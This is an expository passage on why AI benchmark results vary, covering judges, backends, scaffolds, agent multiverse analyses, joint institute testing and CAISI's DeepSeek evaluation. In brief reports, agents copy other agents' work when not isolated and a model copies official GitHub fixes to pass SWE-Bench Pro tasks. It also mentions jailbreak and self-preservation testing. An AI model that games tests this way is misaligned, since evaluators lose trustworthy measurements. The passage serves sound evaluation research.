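### Peer review and imitation

In Menkveld and colleagues' finance study, the human teams' results moved closer together after feedback from reviewers. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the design with 150 AI agents, which tested six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a large US share fund. The agents disagreed widely at first, partly because the questions were imprecise. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it rising by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found it falling by almost 5%. Agents running different models also tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family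 of statistics, and every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used another.

Two AI reviewers then criticised each report. In response, 42% of the agents changed measures, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Next, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Where agents converged on a type of measure, the spread within that group fell by 80 to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. The results for trading volume support this explanation, since agents persuaded by a better argument would mostly have moved in one direction. Instead, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Anyone who wants independent AI analyses therefore has to keep the agents apart. In trial runs without isolation, some agents had found and copied others' work.

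Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, tested claims from 324 published papers that draw on 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a change in the law, that affect some firms and not others. For each paper, agents rebuilt the data, reproduced the main estimate if they could, and listed defensible alternative analyses. Another agent removed the invalid ones, which left 62,409 analyses. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates that claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, 68% of the alternative analyses of a claim kept the published direction, but only 25% also reached a lenient 10% threshold for significance.

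This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the claims are false. The agents found the original data for only eight papers, and a real effect can lose significance when an alternative measure adds noise. Support averaged 41% for the claims the agents had reproduced and 14% for the rest, so some of the apparent fragility may come from imperfect rebuilding. In 50 of 306 claims, a single choice decided the outcome: the claim held in at least half of the analyses under one option and in no more than a tenth under another. This is probably the more useful result for people in a dispute, because two opponents who know which choice matters can argue about it directly.

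### Where agents are poor stand-ins for people

A thousand AI analyses contain much less independent judgement than a thousand human ones would, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges from seven families whose shared errors reduced them to about two independent votes. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, all 150 agents estimated change by fitting a trend, though the instructions may have steered them towards this. No agent tried the method based on relative changes that 58% of Menkveld and colleagues' human teams had used.

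However, agents don't always vary less than people. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code fitted about three times as many statistical models per run as a typical human team. Yet half of its runs included an analysis of the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. On the football data, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found a "yes" in 86% of agents' analyses and 76% of human ones. The agents' conclusions clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were spread more evenly.

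Famous datasets pose a further problem, because a model that remembers the published answer may choose methods that lead to it. An auditor would struggle to spot this, but can catch an agent that recites the answer without running any code.

The way choices are counted can also hide disagreement. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, object that sorting analysts' decisions into a fixed list misses the decisions nobody anticipated. About a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit their list. Gao and Xiao saw the effect of missing choices when they had an OpenAI model repeat their assessments of ten management-journal papers. The model reached the same overall verdict on six, and wherever it had overlooked a decisive choice, the published claim looked more robust than in the original assessment.

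### Cheap analyses in a dispute

Suppose Alder publishes its logs. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, Birch could buy 100 AI analyses for about $170. They would show which ways of treating crashed runs and faulty tasks keep Alder's score above 50%. Birch would learn much less from a single run, because *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differ even between runs of the same model with the same settings.

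Birch could also keep only the run it liked. If one in twenty defensible analyses favours Birch, finding one would take about 20 runs on average and cost $34, and the resulting report might well pass expert review. Alder could have done the same before publishing.

Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an AI-generated analysis also publish the exact prompts and the spread of results across alternatives. Publishing these would expose an instruction like the one that changed Claude Code's verdicts, but it would not stop Birch from running several batches and publishing the most convenient one.

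An m-value would help expose that kind of selection, but only if both companies accept the set of analyses used to calculate it. Miao and colleagues built their set from opposing personas and a neutral one, and they suggest extending the method to AI evaluations, where the choice of benchmark can change the conclusion. Alder and Birch could each write a persona, run both on models from several companies, and pool every analysis that passes an agreed review, which should not be done by either company's own model.

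## Same model, same benchmark, different score

The analyses that Alder and Birch might buy from AI agents all start from Alder's existing logs. If Birch runs the test again, it gets new logs and probably a different score. The cause could be luck, the grading, the software and hardware that run the model, or the scaffold. Researchers have measured these effects by changing one part of the set-up and keeping the rest the same.

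### Rerunning with nothing changed

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one model 23 times on the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use other software as tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of about ±15 points if each model is run only once.

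The agent's inconsistency explains only part of this. On every run, the benchmark's default software has a language model write new marking criteria for each task and an LLM judge apply them. An attempt that passes under one run's criteria might fail under another's. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not regrade the same attempts repeatedly, so they can't say how much of the spread came from the grading.

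SWE-bench Verified has more tasks and grades them with fixed tests, and its scores vary less. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports on 60,000 attempts at the benchmark's problems, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores from single runs still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. If a company announces a two-point gain after one run, the gain may therefore be due entirely to chance.

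### Changing the judge

Yorke (2026) kept the answers fixed in *Behind Aggregate Scores* to study the judge alone. She used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge decides which of two models gave the better answer. Three identical runs with GPT-4.1 as the judge gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. The total barely moved because these changes mostly cancelled out.

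Yorke then told the judge to give its verdict without reasoning first, which also meant dropping some other instructions. The score fell by 4.1 points and 41.6% of the outcomes changed, mostly into ties. In an earlier experiment, she had replaced the GPT-4.1 judge with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score moved by only 0.2 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed. Alder and Birch could therefore get the same total with different judges and still disagree about a large share of the individual repairs.

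Judges matter even more when people disagree about what counts as a pass. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (November 2026), Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined five benchmarks of how readily models comply with harmful requests. Each benchmark has its own prompts and its own scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions and pass mark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a crossed design to test every combination of model, prompts and scorer. They gave all five sets of prompts to 13 open models and had all five scorers grade the same responses.

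One benchmark's scorer rated 97% of the responses to its own prompts as unsafe. Another benchmark's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the responses to those prompts as unsafe. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points when the scorer was swapped and 9.9 points when the prompts were swapped. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models.

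The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks under nearly any combination, but models in the middle moved a lot, and one model adapted for finance ranged across nine positions. Agreement between benchmarks also varied by type of harm, with an average correlation between their rankings of 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. The judges were mostly small or old models, and newer ones might agree more often. But using a better judge would not settle whether a general explanation of how data breaches happen counts as harmful help.

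### Software and hardware

A backend, or inference software, is the program that loads a model and generates its text. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared five backends across three small models, six benchmarks and four groups of settings. With randomness switched off, replacing the reference backend with Ollama changed the scores of Meta's Llama model by 5.5 points on average, but those of Google's Gemma model by only 1 point. Ollama uses a converted copy of the model, which may account for part of the difference.

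The backends' default settings also differ. By default, vLLM stops after 16 tokens, while Ollama sets no limit. Differences that remained with randomness off and settings matched accounted for about 39% of the variance between backends under their defaults. Birch could therefore remove much of this variation by copying Alder's settings, but would need the same backend to remove the rest. The models in this study were tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters each, and none worked as an agent.

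The interface through which testers send requests to a commercial model can also change its score. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the industry's standard one.

Faults in the harness can change scores just as much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes faults found while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. With internet access open, a leading model copied official repairs from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those solutions held up once GitHub was blocked. The other 114 tasks amount to almost 16 points on the 731-task benchmark. Another fault lowered scores. The old grading code could not apply the hidden tests if an agent had edited certain files that those tests also changed, and 44 runs failed as a result.

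Limits on time, memory and processing power can also turn a correct solution into a failure. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of 642 tasks. It had already written a passing repair for 65 of them, so more time could have added at most 13 tasks, or 2 percentage points. Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, sets its limits by first running tasks with far more resources than they should need, then choosing a level that does not affect the scores. Version 4.0, calibrated this way, has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

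### Changing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold (which they call the harness) often matters more than the model on long tasks. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code. The 9.5-point gap is too large to be luck, since the margin of error on the 45.9% is 3.6 points.

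But the scores came from different testers. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, ran the standard scaffold, while Quesma (2026), which charted these results, lists the 55.4% as self-reported. According to Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, some entries on Scale AI's own leaderboard had a limit of 50 turns and others 250. The 9.5-point gap may therefore reflect differences in budget and grading as well as in the scaffold.

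A controlled comparison of scaffolds must keep the other conditions the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026) lists what to hold fixed: the tasks and their computing environment, the exact model, the software that serves it, its context window, the time limit and the random seeds. Prompts, tool formats and retry rules may change because they belong to the scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. In six of nine comparisons, two models swapped places when the scaffold changed.

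The experiment's design made a result like this likely. Zhang and colleagues picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, and their simplest scaffold could not retry a failed tool call or check its work. Three of the six reversals also depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt out of 200. The experiment shows that a scaffold can matter more than the choice among similar models, but not that it usually does.

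Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects when they ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 642 repaired tasks using three scaffolds that programmers already work with. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another. These scaffolds are finished products, which probably differ less from each other than a bare scaffold differs from an elaborate one. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also solved more than 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, which left little room for their scores to differ.

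*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds and five models, reports gaps of up to 28 points for a single model. GAIA tests general assistants that have to search the web and use tools. The prediction was that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the weakest model was the most sensitive, so a model's general ability seems a poor guide to how much its scaffold matters.

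Small tests can exaggerate these differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on tau-bench by 27 points, but this amounted to only 4 of 15 tasks. Rerunning another model with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points, or 2 tasks.

Scaffold effects also look smaller beside the difference between generations of models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified under one scaffold rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Choosing a different finished coding scaffold, within reason, is unlikely to hide a gap that large. Alder and Birch are more likely to disagree about models a few points apart, where the scaffold can determine which model scores higher.

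### How far a ranking survives a new scaffold

A scaffold that adds five points to every model's score does not change their ranking. The ranking can change when a scaffold suits some models better than others, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose Alder's model scores 60% with Alder's scaffold and 50% with Birch's, while Birch's model scores 50% with Alder's scaffold and 60% with Birch's. The two models have the same average score, and so do the two scaffolds, but each company can truthfully report a ten-point lead by testing both models with its own scaffold.

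A crossed design reveals this because it includes all four combinations of model and scaffold. If each company tested only its own model with its own scaffold, both would report 60%, and nobody could separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

With more models and scaffolds, a tester can calculate how reliably the test ranks the models. For k scaffolds, a simple version of the formula is:

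reliability = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / k + residual variance / k)

Model variance measures how much the models differ in their average scores across all scaffolds of the kind under study. Interaction variance measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. Residual variance is the remaining noise in a score. The result lies between 0, where the measured ranking is pure noise, and 1, where the ranking would be the same under any scaffold.

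In an invented example, the three variances are 16, 16 and 4. With one scaffold, reliability is 16 / (16 + 16 + 4), or 0.44. With four scaffolds, it is 16 / (16 + 4 + 1), or 0.76. Reliability is the square of the correlation between the measured scores and the models' true averages, so that correlation rises from about 0.67 to 0.87. If the tester kept one scaffold and added tasks until the residual variance fell to zero, reliability would reach only 16 / (16 + 16), or 0.50.

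In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied a longer version of this formula to almost 30,000 attempts on nine benchmarks in a public collection of agent results. Their version has a separate term for models that do better on particular tasks. This term shrinks with more tasks but not with more scaffolds. They also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, which would be 0.44 in the invented example. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing published research.

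These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The plausible range is 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. Because these ranges don't overlap, the benchmarks probably differ.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to any benchmark would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

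Dan and colleagues' results suggest a more reliable ranking. The scaffold explained just 0.3% of the variation in whether a single attempt succeeded, but even the model explained only 2.7%, because most of the variation came from differences between tasks and from leftover noise, which 642 tasks largely average out. The ranking's reliability depends on how the model's 2.7% compares with the 0.36% explained by the interaction between model and scaffold. The formula then gives a reliability of about 0.85 with one scaffold. This figure is rough because there were only three models and most of the difference between them came from Inkling's lower scores.

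### A test on which outsiders got the same scores

Scores do not always depend this much on the tester. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, with developers' published scores for eight top models from eight developers, released between 2023 and 2025. None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

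The published scores were higher for six of the eight models, but only by 0.7 points on average across all eight. Epoch AI's own scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed a small exaggeration by any one company. It is still evidence that developers don't routinely inflate this score by a large amount.

GPQA-Diamond is easy to repeat because its questions are multiple-choice and need no scaffold or judge. The result gives Birch a reason to trust Alder's score on similar tests, but it is weak evidence about a test in which an agent spends an hour editing files.

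### What more runs and more tasks can fix

Averaging more runs reduces the effect of luck in an agent's attempts and a judge's verdicts. With LiveMCPBench's standard deviation of 5.4 points, about 29 runs would bring the standard error of the average down to 1 point. But repeating the same tasks does not show how the model would do on others. Adding tasks helps show this and also averages out some of the luck.

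Neither helps when the set-up biases every run in the same direction. Yorke's judge that skipped the reasoning was far more consistent than the default one, giving 49.3 and 49.4 on its two runs, but both scores were about 4 points below the default average. Running it a hundred times would only make the lower score look more certain. The same is true of a harness that lets agents copy the answers, a backend that cuts them off, or a scaffold that happens to suit one model.

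Testers should fix faults in a harness, since averaging scores from a broken harness and a working one is meaningless. When several choices are defensible, as with scaffolds and judges, testers can run more than one and report how much the result changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest using at least two models and two scaffolds.

More varied tasks can help if the claim is about agents' abilities in general. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. (These figures resemble the invented ones only by accident.)

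Sometimes the scaffold is part of what the test is meant to measure. A customer who buys a coding agent gets the model and scaffold together, so any advantage from the pairing is real. Hardy and colleagues found that existing benchmarks rank such pairs very reliably, at 0.94 to 0.99, even where they rank the underlying models poorly. Epoch AI accordingly reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, wants to compare models, so its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes testing them all with one plain scaffold. The ranking may still depend on which scaffold CAIS chose.

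If Alder claims that its product fixes 68% of the bugs, Birch should therefore test it with Alder's scaffold. If Alder claims that its model is better than Birch's, both models need to run with several scaffolds, including each company's own. A claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous has to be judged by the model's highest score, because someone who wants to misuse the model can choose the scaffold. If the model completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks with one scaffold and 20% with each of three others, the relevant score for safety is 60%, not the average of 30%.

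## Institutes, companies and governments testing the same models

When separate organisations test the same model, many settings differ at once, and the testers may not notice until their scores disagree. They can usually find the cause by sharing their code and logs with each other. Friendly institutes have done this, but rival companies and governments have more reason to keep theirs private.

### Three institutes, one model

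In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded the settings they chose. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the results as a pilot for later joint tests.

One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After the fix, Singapore measured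 96.2%. The 89.9% had not looked wrong by itself, so without the logs the institutes might have attributed the gap to the model.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately varied their prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 on a measure that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US had the model reason before answering, spent extra time writing detailed instructions for this test, and got 82.7.

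Sharing the code explained the gap between the UK and US results but could not close it, because neither had made a mistake. The UK had tested the model with a plain request, while the US had tested it after a tester refined the prompt. The network proposed reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies. It also suggested that institutes preregister joint tests and agree in advance on how to report negative results.

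The institutes acknowledged that both tests were probably already too easy to tell good models apart. No government therefore had much to lose from a low score, which made it easy to be candid.

### Agents, from an agreed baseline

The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its third exercise, in 2025, covered agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The US was not among the nine members that took part, although they used an American version of one benchmark's code.

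For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office first agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python code. They ran two models on two sets of puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string in a computer system. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time.

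Most changes to the settings had little effect. Neither adding instructions nor removing a single tool made a significant difference. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in the harder set, but doubling its token allowance produced almost no new successes. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. The small effect of settings is encouraging for institutes that want to divide up the work, but both models did so badly on the harder puzzles that no setting had much chance to change their results.

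The agents also encountered faults in their virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute warns that these faults may have lowered the scores, though stronger models might have worked around them.

The two accounts of the exercise contradict each other on one result. Seah and colleagues report that Model E's success rate fell at high temperatures while Model F's hardly changed. UK AISI's account swaps the two models. The error is probably in the summary, since the full report repeats its version in several places. But the network withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't rerun the test to check which version is correct.

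In another part of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of private data, Singapore ran the tests and the other members helped grade the transcripts in nine languages. Depending on the language, one LLM judge disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks and another on 23 to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The human graders also disagreed among themselves, for instance over whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it. Everyone was reading the same transcripts, so sharing more data would not have resolved these disagreements.

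*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by institutes in Singapore and South Korea. The institutes agreed on 12 routine tasks, such as processing refunds, then built separate test environments to see whether the environment affected the findings. In Korea's version, the agent calls a simulated user as one of its tools, while Singapore's software alternates between the agent and the user.

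None of the three agents the institutes tested handled every scenario both correctly and safely. That conclusion would probably hold under almost any change of environment, because a single failure is enough to support it. Opponents may find the grading rules more useful. The institutes replaced broad criteria, such as whether an email disclosed sensitive information, with narrow ones, such as whether it disclosed a password-like key. They also left a criterion out of the safety score if the agent never reached the risky step, and counted how often that happened. Otherwise, an agent that wasn't capable of sending an email would get credit for not leaking information in one.

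### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to avoid interrupting the tests. Most of the tests measured how models tend to behave rather than what they can do, but the arrangement could also be used for capability tests.

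Neither company's models did better on every test. OpenAI found that the Claude models protected hidden instructions as well as its own best models or slightly better. They did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In tests for invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors.

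Anthropic's tests included flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

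Anthropic's favourable assessment of o3 is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own, because Anthropic had no reason to favour a rival's model. OpenAI also reported a correction in Claude's favour. Its automatic grader had made errors in one jailbreak scenario, and once OpenAI allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3.

OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, partly because each company knows its own models much better. One of its tests shows how bias can enter unintentionally. Human testers had developed manipulative conversations by probing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Attacks fitted to one model's weaknesses tend to make other models look stronger, so the bias here favoured Claude. It would have favoured OpenAI's models if the testers had developed the attacks against Claude.

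The companies shared less with each other than the institutes had. They ran different tests, so neither had to explain why its results differed from the other's. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before it published its findings, which made poor results for its older models less damaging. It called the exercise a pilot and wrote that more standardised testing software would make future rounds easier.

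### An American agency tests a Chinese model

The US institute, called CAISI since 2025, has tested Chinese models in a much less friendly setting. Its 2025 evaluation found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates", MeriTalk reported. But CAISI cautioned that its report was not a claim that any model is better overall.

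Officials also influence which results are published. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, and that the results then went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. A Chinese reader may therefore wonder what other results remain unpublished, even if every published number is right.

In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI wrote that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

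DeepSeek's own claim was more modest. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published before CAISI's evaluation, the company estimated that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months on reasoning. In its internal agent tests, the model approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which was about five months old when CAISI ran its tests. So the "two months" is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores, and the two sides' own estimates differ by two to five months.

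CAISI compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others, on nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Who holds the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% (estimated) | Public |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | Public |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% | CAISI |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | Public |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | Public |
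| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | ARC Prize Foundation |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 100% | 97% | Public |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96% | 96% | Public |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 99% | 96% | Public |

CAISI took several steps that an opponent would ask for. It ran DeepSeek's model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and gave all models the same plain scaffold and token limits. It states that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it unlikely that CAISI had set up the model badly. It published results that favoured DeepSeek too, reporting that the model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

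### What 460 points mean

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, which psychometricians developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In the simple version that CAISI chose, each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The odds that a model succeeds at a task, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of success. When two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which doesn't depend on the task's difficulty.

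CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It then put the abilities on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where 400 points correspond to ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 got 1260 and DeepSeek V4 got 800, a difference of 460 points, which gives 10^(460/400), or about 14 times the odds. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the ratio lies between about 11 and 18.

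On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of success. If DeepSeek V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 61%. But if DeepSeek V4 has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has 99%, only nine points more, which is why the two models' scores on the maths tests hardly differ.

No benchmark in the table has the two models as far apart as fourteen times the odds, but averaging over easy and hard tasks hides part of the difference. For example, if the weaker model solves 93% of the easy half of a benchmark and 7% of the hard half, it scores 50%. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve more than 99% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, for a score of 75%. The odds calculated from those two overall scores differ only by a factor of 3.

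The dispute with DeepSeek also concerns a gap smaller than 460 points. DeepSeek's benchmarks suggested that its model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI rated Opus 4.6 at 999, which is 199 points above DeepSeek V4, or about three times the odds.

Assigning each model a single ability is a strong simplification, because it implies that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in odds on a maths problem as on a hacking puzzle. The table suggests otherwise, so the overall rating depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. CAISI weighted its five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

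Plain averages of the nine scores are much cruder than CAISI's method, but they show how much the weighting matters. If every benchmark counts equally, GPT-5.5 leads by about 14 points. If every domain counts equally, it leads by 20, because the three maths tests then make up a fifth of the total instead of a third. Neither weighting is wrong, since some readers care more about hacking and others about maths, and a published table lets them apply their own weights.

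### Which of the decisive tests an outsider can repeat

CAISI's conclusion about DeepSeek V4 is open to objection because outsiders can't check some of the tests on which the model did worst. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on three benchmarks. Only CAISI holds the tasks for one of them, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the US government, holds the tasks for the second, ARC-AGI-2, and may have shown them to a few others. CAISI later described the third, a hacking benchmark, as public, so a Chinese institute could run DeepSeek's downloadable model on it without asking anyone.

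Dropping the two non-public tests and weighting the four remaining domains equally cuts GPT-5.5's average lead from 20 points to about 13, so the gap does not depend entirely on secret tasks. Dropping the hacking benchmark as well cuts the lead to less than 5 points. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of that benchmark's tasks and estimated the 32% with its statistical model. The most useful thing an outside critic could do is run DeepSeek V4 on the full benchmark.

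Keeping PortBench private guards against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for the kind of fault that lowered Singapore's GSM8K score by more than 6 points. If PortBench's software mishandled some quirk of DeepSeek's model, matching the model's GPQA score would not reveal this, because GPQA does not involve an agent. There are technical ways to let an opponent check a secret test, but readers of CAISI's published evaluation have to take CAISI's word for the PortBench results.

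DeepSeek V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%. Both models may have seen public test material, or PortBench may simply be harder for models of this strength. Because the two drops are so similar, a hostile American reader would also be wrong to treat the table as evidence that DeepSeek in particular trained its model on public tests.

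### Converting scores into months

To get its figure of eight months, CAISI also had to estimate when US models first reached the ability that the Chinese model has now. Independent analysts make the same comparison with other sets of tests. Using its own index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14, so CAISI's figure is close to that average. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models from any country have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

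Individual lags are much less certain than these averages. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in the same month as CAISI's test of DeepSeek, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), released in April 2026. Some of the error is probably common to all the models, which would make comparisons between them more certain than the interval suggests.

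In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compares two estimates of how far Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July 2026, trailed the US frontier. The model was about one and a half months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, while Epoch AI uses a form of item response theory to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates models. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index as a measure of general ability and regards Artificial Analysis's as a measure of everyday usefulness.

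The size of the gap also depends on the direction of the comparison. The backward gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the forward gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. From fitted trends, scaling01 estimated a backward gap of about six months, but projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch. Two governments could therefore report different gaps from the same analysis.

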